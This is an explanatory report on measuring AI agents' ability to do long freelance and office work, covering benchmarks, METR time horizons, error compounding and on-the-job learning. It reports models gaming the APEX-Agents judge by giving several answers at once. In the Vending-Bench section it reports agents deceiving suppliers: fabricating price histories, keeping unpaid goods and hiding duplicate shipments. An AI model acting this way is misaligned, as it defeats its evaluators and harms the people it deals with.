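The spending limit didn't hold back the first agents, which spent an average of $2.34 per project and so usually submitted their work long before reaching it. Time and software weren't the whole problem either. The team told Brand and Burnham that it had extended the time limit and installed more programs before testing Opus 4.5, which still completed only about 4% of projects. Opus 4.6 then completed 4.17%, or ten projects, in Anthropic's own Claude Cowork scaffold.

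The second agent, a critic, was meant to keep the first from stopping too early. According to the Center for AI Safety, agents tend to overrate their own output. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief, as a demanding client would, and the first agent revises until the critic is satisfied or the money runs out. The center found that this improved results and let agents produce better work when given a larger budget.

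With all these changes in place, GPT-5.5 completed 6.25% of the projects, Opus 4.8 completed 8.33% and Fable 5 completed 15.8%. The older scores come from the older setups, so nobody can say how much of the rise from 4.17% is due to better models. The July models are easier to compare with each other. Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 with the same kind of scaffold and the same time limit. Its spending limit was three times as high, but the center set it higher because Fable 5 costs more per word, so most of the difference probably comes from the model. Fable 5 still failed the ring project. Its ring looked far better than earlier attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude.

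In early July, Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported that Fable 5 had passed 16.1% of projects, slightly more than the final 15.8%. US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. If the other 22 had all failed, the article notes, the rate would have been 14.6%. The 16.1% and 14.6% figures both fit 35 successes (35/218 and 35/240). The final rate corresponds to 38 of 240, so Fable 5 apparently passed three of the last 22 projects.

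The setup affects scores on the other benchmarks too. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a longer prompt for GDPval that told it to convert its documents to images and look at them before submitting. The share of runs in which it did so rose from 15% to 97%. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and its win rate rose by five points. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) tests agents with different sets of tools on APEX-Agents. It warns against comparing its scores directly with those on the public leaderboard, partly because the leaderboard uses maximum reasoning effort and the study uses default settings.

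### Why an AI judge passed too much work

The Center for AI Safety also tried to automate the grading. Its judge was an AI agent that opened the AI's and the professional's files in real applications, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. People had accepted 3.3% of the output of four older agents, and the researchers calibrated the judge by adjusting a single threshold until it accepted about the same share of that output.

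They then gave the judge work from two newer models. People had accepted 15 of GPT-5.5's 240 projects (6.25%), but the judge accepted 43 (17.9%). For Opus 4.8, people had accepted 20 of 240 (8.33%) and the judge accepted 45 (18.8%). The judge must therefore have passed at least 28 GPT-5.5 projects and at least 25 Opus 4.8 projects that people rejected.

The calibration was weaker than it looks because a threshold controls only how many projects the judge passes, not which ones. With four agents and 240 projects each, a 3.3% acceptance rate is only about 32 acceptances, and the judge could have matched that total while passing many of the wrong projects. The older agents' failures were also often obvious, like an empty folder or an eight-second video. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, so the judge has to detect subtler ones.

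An agent that can't operate the software well enough to do a project will also struggle to check somebody else's attempt. For example, one client asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, which an architect would normally make from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was a misshapen object without surface textures. To discover this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program, move around in it and compare the model with the picture. Today's agents are weakest at this kind of computer use.

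The critic in the new scaffold may have made the judge's task harder. Before the July models submitted their work, this AI critic had flagged the flaws it could detect, and the models had tried to fix them. The remaining flaws were more likely to be ones that an AI would miss.

The judge did rank the models in almost the same order as the human results, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 is a perfect match). The center therefore considers such a judge useful for tracking relative progress but not for estimating how much work AI can do. OpenAI reached a similar view of its automated grader for GDPval, which agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The grader was less reliable on work by OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because models tend to favor their own output.

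### Scores since February

Most of the newer GDPval scores come from AI judges. The company Artificial Analysis compares models with one another on GDPval's public tasks, without a human baseline, and Opus 5.5 leads its ranking. Artificial Analysis' earlier *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) implied that Opus 4.6 would beat GPT-5.2 about 70% of the time. The official top score in February, 74% for GPT-5.2 Pro, may therefore have understated what the best model could do.

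Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* gives Opus 5.5 a score of 88.3% on GDPval. This is an average grade from an AI judge on 213 of the public tasks (Mercor, *Benchmarking methodology*), not a win-or-tie rate. Mercor also had experts write 132 new tasks in the same style, and Opus 5.5 scored 75.8% on those. The new tasks may be harder, or developers may have trained their models on the public tasks or very similar ones. If they did, the 88.3% overstates how well Opus 5.5 handles unfamiliar work.

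APEX-Agents had a different problem, which Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*. In July 2026, Mercor noticed that models were raising their scores by giving several answers at once. The judge only checked whether the right answer was present, so a model that reported one valuation based on the mean and another based on the median could pass if either was right. A banker who did this would be leaving the decision to the client. Mercor replaced the judge, told models to commit to one answer, and cut the benchmark to 240 tasks after experts checked that each had a single right answer.

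Fable 5.1 led the revised benchmark in September with 68.6%, and by late November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 84.2%. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that clearer tasks raised scores overall, so only part of the rise from 30% in February is progress. But the rise from 68.6% to 84.2% took less than three months and happened on the revised version. Consistency has also improved. In September, GPT-6 Astra solved 56.3% of the tasks on all four attempts.

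On the Remote Labor Index, Anthropic's later 41.3% for Fable 5.2 may also owe something to a different scaffold or a larger budget.

### Complete instructions and no questions

Brand and Burnham think high scores on these benchmarks would show that people can delegate tasks to AI, not that AI can do whole jobs, partly because agents get all their instructions at the start. The Remote Labor Index prompt includes the instruction "Do not ask any questions", and the APEX-Agents prompt rules out asking for help or clarification.

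Before an agent saw a project in the index, researchers went back to the freelancer about any unclear brief or missing file and added what the agent would need. The index also excludes work that depends on talking to clients or working in a team, such as tutoring and project management. An agent that completed all 240 projects could take over many freelance commissions with a clear brief, which would be a much larger effect than speeding up an office worker. But freelancers would still have work when clients don't yet know what to ask for.

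To test how much complete instructions matter, OpenAI cut the GDPval prompts to 42% of their length on average, removing details such as where to find a number in the files or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Experts rated 89% of the original tasks as well specified, meaning that the instructions were about as clear and detailed as they would expect at work. The full prompts are therefore reasonably realistic as instructions from a manager handing over a task, but they don't test the earlier work of defining it.

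Mercor asked 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers how they spend their time, and used the answers to design APEX-Agents. Core activities such as financial modeling and legal research took up less than half of it (47%). Meetings and communication took 28%, and the rest went to administration, learning and unproductive time. Some core activities also involve other people. Consultants, for example, spend about a tenth of their core time in contact with customers.

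The revised APEX-Agents is slightly closer to office work. The prompt no longer contains every detail, so an agent may have to search old emails or chats to learn, for instance, which convention a team uses in its calculations. The system prompt tells agents that these messages may contain such information, but Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched them in only about 15% of their runs. Both did considerably better in the runs where they searched.

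## The view that long tasks are the obstacle

A job can last for years and its projects for months, but even benchmarks of paid work mostly use tasks that take a professional hours or days. An agent could do well on all of these benchmarks and still be useless for a six-month project if it forgets in April what the client ruled out in January, or bases months of work on a figure it got wrong.

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that tasks at work depend on one another and that goals may change during the work. Lee expects this to matter more as AI takes on work that lasts weeks or months, so the abilities researchers can measure may increasingly differ from the ones people care about.

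*Vending-Bench* (2025) starts from a similar puzzle. Models had expert knowledge in many academic fields, yet they had not become "digital co-workers" that do most remote work. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had speculated that the reason was a lack of long-term coherence, the ability to keep working sensibly at something for a long time.

This view could explain much of the gap between AI performance in mathematics and in freelance work. A model can answer a hard mathematics question in one stretch of reasoning, while even an easy animation job takes many steps that depend on one another. It could also explain why scores on freelance work are rising so fast, since a small fall in the error rate would make much longer jobs possible.

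### METR's time horizon

The research organization METR turned task length into a measure of AI ability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take seconds. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers recorded how long the successful attempts took. Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times.

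For each agent, they fitted a curve that predicts the chance of success, p, from the human completion time, t:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The fit finds the two numbers h and β that best match the agent's results. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and σ(0) is one half, so h is the length of task at which the curve predicts 50% success. With natural logarithms, the formula simplifies to:

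p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour and β = 1 would succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of real agents were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

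The human times also come from people new to the project, like a freelancer or a recent hire. When METR tried the method on its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the maintainers did. At that ratio, an eight-hour horizon covers work that a maintainer would finish in about half an hour to an hour and a half.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a project has n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the project. If the mistakes are independent of one another, the chance of finishing is p^n. To find the number of steps at which this falls to 50%, set p^n = 0.5 and solve:

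n = ln 0.5 / ln p

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. For an agent that is right 99.9% of the time, the figure is about 693 steps. The two would score almost the same on a benchmark of single steps, but the second can handle projects ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that short tests can therefore make progress look slow when its economic value is growing quickly.

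Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data, using minutes of human work in place of steps. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute, it has a half-life, as a radioactive atom does, and the half-life equals its time horizon:

chance of success = (1/2)^(t/h)

METR regards its current measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, so this example uses a hypothetical agent with a 40-hour horizon, which finishes a week-long project half the time. If its chance of success halves with every 40 hours of work, it finishes a 160-hour project (1/2)^4 of the time, or about 6%.

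Under the same model, the longest task that the agent completes with probability q is h × ln q / ln 0.5, so a client who needs higher reliability has to assign shorter tasks. For the 40-hour agent, the limit is about 13 hours at 80% reliability and only 35 minutes at 99%. A client who can tolerate only one failure in a hundred could therefore give it almost none of the tasks that count as long on a benchmark.

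Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. The constant-rate model predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was a quarter as long (15 minutes against 59), which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes.

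People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant rate would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested they may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also noted that the human curve pools people of different ability, which would produce the same pattern even if each person failed at a constant rate.

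### What a success curve can't settle

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate. A reanalysis of METR's data had used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which adds a number k:

chance of success = (1/2)^((t/h)^k)

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. METR's own formula fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, so there are at least three candidates. They make quite different predictions for the agent with a 40-hour horizon:

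| | Constant failure rate | METR's formula with β = 1 | Weibull curve with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 80% success | 13 hours | 10 hours | 6 hours |
| Longest task at 99% success | 35 minutes | 24 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Success on a 160-hour task | 6% | 20% | 20% |

If either of the other curves is right, assuming a constant rate therefore underestimates how often agents succeed at very long tasks and overestimates how often they succeed at short ones. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish them because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them accurately.

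Even the finding that the failure rate falls may come from mixing different tasks together. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half the tasks of every length, and one hour on the rest. It will succeed on 72% of one-hour tasks, 25% of ten-hour tasks and 23% of eleven-hour tasks. On a single curve, the risk of failure appears to fall from 28% in the first hour to 7% in the eleventh, although the rate is constant within every task.

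Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a METR curve with β below 1 is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task. METR ran each task several times, and Zhao used the agreement between runs to separate differences among tasks from changes in the failure rate within a task. Zhao found no evidence that the rate falls, and for several of the strongest models it appeared to rise. However, this conclusion assumes that the opening of a long task is no harder than a short task, and Zhao's experiments show that this can be false.

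*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers another reading, in which a task's length works like a chess rating. Chess ratings predict who will win a game, and METR's formula has the same form if we treat the agent as playing against the task. With β = 1, the agent's chance of winning is h / (h + t). In this reading, a long task is a stronger opponent and need not be a chain of steps that could each go wrong.

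METR's results for GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, fit this reading better than the half-life model. If GPT-5's failure rate were constant and the same for every task, it would have had a 40% to 63% chance of success on any task that takes a person between 90 minutes and three hours. Instead, it always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so its success depended mostly on the particular task. Longer tasks in METR's collection are harder for AI, but the curve alone can't show that their length makes them hard.

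### Planning a long project

An agent could fail at a six-month project because it planned badly, made mistakes carrying out a good plan, or knew no more about the client in the sixth month than in the first. A time horizon doesn't distinguish between these causes, and progress on one may not help with the others.

Poor planning was not the most common problem in METR's early tests. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs by two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the newer o1, and sorted them by cause:

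| Cause of failure | GPT-4 (31 runs) | o1 (32 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Mistakes in reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating actions that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The numbers are small, and o1 failed on harder tasks than GPT-4 did. The tasks also had clear goals and took hours at most, so they required little planning. A six-month project requires someone to decide what to do first, what can wait and who needs which result.

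A good plan might remove much of the difficulty that length adds to a task. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, argues that few tasks are long by nature. Several people can't share an hour of debugging, because each change depends on what the last one revealed. But a month of software work usually splits into parts that different people can do at the same time, and a year of work almost always does. If large projects could always be split this way, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could complete projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the pieces.

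Cotra, who works at METR, thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from an overall picture that the task list doesn't capture. Splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs the overall picture might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to write far more documentation than a human team would, and she expects the approach to work surprisingly well for a large class of software projects.

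### Carrying out a plan

Sinha and colleagues designed a test in which the model only has to carry out steps. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. Each turn, it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The words serve as the plan, and the dictionary contains all the knowledge the model needs.

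All but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first step. Qwen3-32B, which had to answer without reasoning first, was the best model in this experiment, but even it kept the total correct for 15 turns in fewer than half of its attempts. A constant error rate would have to be over 4% per step to cause that many failures, far above the model's error rate on the first step. Its mistakes became more frequent as the task went on.

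To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. When the history had no errors, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors it contained, the more their accuracy dropped, and larger models were just as susceptible as smaller ones. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. It may occur because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake.

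Self-conditioning violates the independence that p^n assumes, and it makes long tasks harder than the formula predicts. But it disappeared in "thinking" models, which are trained to reason at length before they answer. At turn 100, Qwen3's thinking versions were equally accurate whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right.

Thinking models could also do far more steps at once. In 2025, GPT-5 added up 2,176 words in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made roughly one mistake in 10,000 steps. At that rate, simple slips are unlikely to explain failures in projects with a few hundred steps. Still, the test is much simpler than a real project, where an agent chooses among many possible actions of varying difficulty. Sinha and colleagues describe progress on the test as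 necessary but not sufficient.

Longer tasks can still make a model less accurate, even with its reasoning switched on. In Zhao's experiments, Qwen3-8B used reasoning to work through a chain of small calculations in which each result fed into the next. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when those were the whole task, but in only 573 when the same steps were the first half of a 48-step task. Most of the difference seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop on a longer version of the task.

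Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the chain as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate result. Its error rate fell back to about its level on a short task. This supports Cotra's idea of splitting long work into pieces, at least where someone can verify each result before passing it on.

### Learning on the job

Patel (2025) gave the best-known version of the argument about learning in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*. He hosts a podcast and had probably spent over a hundred hours building AI tools to help produce it. He rated the models five out of ten at jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. These are short tasks, so neither planning nor accumulated errors can explain the mediocre results. Patel was bothered that the models never improved. His human editors had become very good by noticing many small things about what works for the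 audience, and he had no comparable way to teach a model.

Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. A model picks up a user's preferences during a session but loses them when the session ends. When a session grew long, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code condensed its memory into a summary. Patel found that the agent would then undo an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it.

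The length that matters here is the time it takes to learn the job, rather than the length of the task, as in METR's curve. An AI may be unable to do an hour's work if doing it well takes six months of knowing the client. Patel therefore expected that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped in 2025. He gave even odds that by 2032, AI would learn on the job as well as a human in any white-collar work.

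According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, shared Patel's view, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic about fixing this. *Prosaic Continual Learning* explains that trying to fix it by continuing to train a model on its daily experience usually causes "catastrophic forgetting", in which the new training damages what the model could do before. It proposes that long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation could provide most of the same benefit without changing the model.

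Results from 2026 give this proposal some support. *EdgeBench* (2026) gave Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks and compared one continuous run, in which the agent kept its files and feedback, with the best of six fresh two-hour attempts. The continuous runs did better, so the agent was learning from its experience and not only getting more chances. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that agents could learn from the feedback they receive in the ordinary course of their work, without any change to the underlying model. The stored experience also helped a different model. Agents may have an advantage over human employees here, because a company can't copy what one employee knew to the next.

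Benchmark builders have started to test learning directly. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) runs 20 models through the same 18 environments with and without their saved experience. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) sets a sequence of assignments in which later ones build on earlier ones. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compares several ways of keeping experience. In one, the agent writes down lessons after each attempt and reads them before the next, which is similar to the saxophone lesson that Patel thought could never work.

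Patel's description of models that lose everything at the end of a session no longer fits agents that keep such records. His main claim is harder to assess, because working for twelve hours on a task with frequent feedback is very different from working for six months with a client who rarely explains what was wrong. A written lesson can still omit a detail that later matters.

### A simulated year in business

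The original Vending-Bench isolated long-term coherence by having agents run a simulated vending machine. Each task, such as ordering stock or setting a price, was easy, but the agents' performance often deteriorated as the simulation went on.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives the agent $500 and one simulated year, and the score is the money in its account at the end. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes runs that take up many millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, with daily fees, delayed deliveries and suppliers who try to take advantage of the agent. The best published average is $15,515, by GPT-6 Astra. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds three models that were new in September:

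| Model | Average balance after a year |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |

These agents don't lose coherence the way the first version's did, since the best of them multiplied its starting money by about 31. But Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could make around $63,000 in the year, about four times as much. The remaining shortfall may have more to do with how well the agents run the business than with whether they stay coherent for a year.

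The ranking also differs from those on shorter office tasks. Opus 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis' comparison on GDPval tasks, but here it earned less than its predecessor, Opus 5. That difference could be chance, since the margin of error on Opus 5's average is about as large, but Opus 5.5 was also well behind both GPT-6 models.

Some of the profits came from deceiving suppliers. Andon Labs reports that Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. Real suppliers would probably stop delivering or sue, so these balances may overstate how well the agents would do in an actual business.

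Bad decisions in a real business can also take weeks to show their effects. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) describes a 90-day simulation of a wholesale company built around this problem. A customer who receives too few goods orders less some weeks later without complaining, and the company has no record of the sales it lost while a shelf was empty. An agent can carry out every step correctly and still lose money because it never connects the falling orders with its own decision a month earlier.

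### Catching and repairing mistakes

The strongest objection to the compounding-error model is that most mistakes at work aren't final. People often misread figures or open the wrong file, and they usually notice and correct the mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats p^n as only a baseline and describes a model with three states. A run starts clean and picks up an error with probability q at each step. Once it contains an error, it has probability r of returning to clean and probability b of failing for good at each step.

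An error in this model eventually proves fatal with probability b / (r + b). If errors are rare, the chance of a fatal one at each step is therefore about:

q × b / (r + b)

With an error rate of 1% and no repairs, the agent reaches its 50% point after 69 steps, as before. If it repairs nine errors out of ten (r = 9b), the rate of fatal errors drops to 0.1% and the 50% point moves to about 693 steps. The agent would gain as much by making a tenth as many errors and repairing none.

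Agents repair many of their mistakes. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reports a manual analysis of successful runs on 36 tasks. The agent noticed and fixed an error of its own in 39% to 44% of these runs, depending on how it had been trained. Under the formula p^n, every run with a fixed error would have counted as a failure. The drop in repeated actions between GPT-4 and o1 also suggests that agents can recover from mistakes.

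Agents recover from mistakes much more reliably when they get a signal that they made one. *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated world where they have to survive, found that most eventually recovered from explicit errors, such as a rejected command. When no error message appeared, they prepared incompletely and skipped steps at the end of long routines. A visible progress counter helped them stay on track, but they could still forget minor steps that it didn't count.

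Silent errors are especially damaging in office software. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) collected 619 failed runs by six models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, on computer tasks that averaged more than 60 steps. Agents often made a mistake early and kept building on it. A model can keep only a limited number of screenshots in view, and agents were much less likely to recover once they could no longer see the screenshot showing the original mistake. They then mostly patched the symptoms. For example, an agent that pastes the wrong column into a spreadsheet might later notice a strange total in its report and correct only the total.

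*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites similar evidence from other studies. In 2,518 recorded runs, agents rarely caught their own errors and often failed to recover from the first one. GPT-4's edits in an older coding scaffold eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. These comparisons may exaggerate the harm from an error, because hard tasks produce more first errors and more later ones. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, also describes failures that cluster at a particular stage of a run, which a constant failure rate can't explain.

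*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) concludes that agents fail on long tasks mainly because they can't see their first error, rather than because they make errors often. A signal from outside can help them recover when they don't manage it alone. The critic in the newer Remote Labor Index scaffold is one way to provide such a signal.

Task length should therefore be a much smaller obstacle in some jobs than in others. A programmer's agent gets an error message or a failed test within seconds of many mistakes, so it can work for a long time by fixing them as they appear. An agent that prepares a quote for a hospital from last year's price list gets no such warning, because the file opens and the totals add up. The supplier may discover the mistake only when it has to honor the price.

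## Why tasks of weeks or months are hard to measure

To test whether length is what stops AI from doing a six-month project, researchers would need tasks that take people weeks or months, and they have very few. Benchmarks of paid work mostly use tasks that take hours or days, and in April 2026 the hardest tasks in METR's collection took about 30 hours. Few benchmark tasks are long enough to resemble part of a job.

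### What a month of human work costs

A time horizon is a human completion time, so somebody has to do a task before an AI's result on it means anything. Suppose a task takes 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, and three experts each do it for $100 an hour:

3 × 160 × $100 = $48,000

At that price, 50 such tasks cost $2.4 million before anyone runs an AI on them. The hourly rate is only an illustration, but Lee reports that METR pays at least $50 an hour, so a single 160-hour attempt would cost METR $8,000 or more.

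The $2.4 million estimate also assumes that all three experts succeed on each task. METR averages the times of successful attempts only, and in its early data people succeeded on little more than a fifth of 12-hour tasks. If one attempt in five succeeds, getting three successes takes about 15 attempts, and the cost for 50 tasks rises to $12 million. The cost would be lower if the people who fail give up early.

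Even then, the measurement would be rough. If an agent tries each of the 50 tasks once and succeeds on half, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. Under METR's formula with β = 1, the agent's horizon could be from 90 to 285 hours.

Money may not be the main obstacle. On a podcast from Epoch AI, the benchmark developer Tom Adamczewski argued that good benchmarks become more valuable as AI becomes more powerful, so budgets can rise with costs. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, suggested thinking of the budget as a percentage of AI companies' revenue. He also thinks a benchmark that models saturate on the day of its release is still useful, because it shows what they can do.

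People with enough time are harder to find. Lee doubts that METR could recruit many experienced programmers for tasks of several weeks, since a lot of them would have to quit their jobs. Someone working ten hours a week in the evenings would need 16 weeks to finish a 160-hour task.

They would also have to work without AI for all that time, and METR has already had trouble finding people who will. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up study of how much AI speeds up software developers. Some developers refused to take part or kept certain work out of the study because they expected AI to make the work faster.

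### How METR ran out of long tasks

METR's original collection, from March 2025, had 170 tasks, 14 of which take people eight hours or more. *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, has 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because a description was confusing, an agent could cheat or the scoring had errors.

The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of these, one fewer than before. The other 26 have estimated times. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that only 29% of tasks in the whole collection have estimated times, and that there are typically about four human attempts per task. Human data are therefore scarcest for the tasks that are most informative about jobs.

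Changing the collection of tasks also changed the results for the same models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Horizons mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which made progress look faster and shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty because it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

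By the end of February, the new collection was nearly saturated too. According to Cotra, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. METR first estimated the model's time horizon at 14.5 hours, but METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed that estimate to 8 or 20 hours. METR's later estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

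The choice of statistical method also began to matter more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. METR's curve also has only two adjustable numbers, so an agent that improves at very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon, as METR (2026) had explained in January.

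In May, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It added its warning about measurements above 16 hours at the same time. Only five of the 228 tasks took 16 hours or more. If all five take exactly 16 hours and β is 1, an agent with a horizon of 8.5 hours would solve 1.7 of them on average, and one with a horizon of 55 hours would solve 3.9. Roughly two tasks therefore separate an agent that can do about a day's work from one that can do more than a week's.

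### The November 2026 update

METR published its next update on November 20. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. It also added tasks that depend on judgment, and the models did worse on those.

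If nobody has finished a task, its length has to be estimated. Where METR had no reliable human times for the earlier collection, it used experts' estimates or the time its own quality testers took. Estimates are probably worse for long projects, because people often underestimate how long those will take. If experts guess half the true time for every long task, the measured horizon of an agent that can do those tasks will also be about half its true value.

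*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that the best agents, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months for task length. In January, Cotra forecast that agents would reach 24-hour tasks by the end of 2026. In March, she guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours if anyone could measure it. A 40-hour work week lies between these figures. The new doubling time, about 110 days, also lies between METR's earlier estimates of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, so it doesn't clearly show a speedup or a slowdown.

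If the horizon is now 40 hours and keeps doubling at this rate, the number of months until it reaches a length of T hours is:

3.6 × log₂(T / 40)

This gives about seven months for a 160-hour task and 17 months for a 1,000-hour task (roughly half a year of full-time work). The horizon would double before the programmer working in the evenings finished a 160-hour task.

The projection could easily be wrong. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four statistical models to the results on the 228 tasks. All four fit the data equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differ greatly.

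It is also unclear how much harder a month-long task is for AI than a week-long one. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the data. They found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

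If Cotra is right that month-long software projects mostly consist of shorter pieces, an agent that can do a week's work may already be close to doing a month's. One of her colleagues at METR has proposed measuring long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need. A project that 20 people could split up and finish in a week would then count as a week's work, regardless of their total hours.

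### Errors in the human times

Errors in the human times have a large effect on the horizons but very little on how fast they grow. METR treats the average of the successful human attempts as the exact length of a task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data and finds that allowing for uncertainty in these times makes the confidence intervals of the horizons 14% wider.

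Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If three people finish a task in six hours and a fourth gives up after ten, the successful attempts still average six hours, but the fourth attempt suggests that the task typically takes longer. Raising the estimated human time for a task raises the horizons of the agents that solved it.

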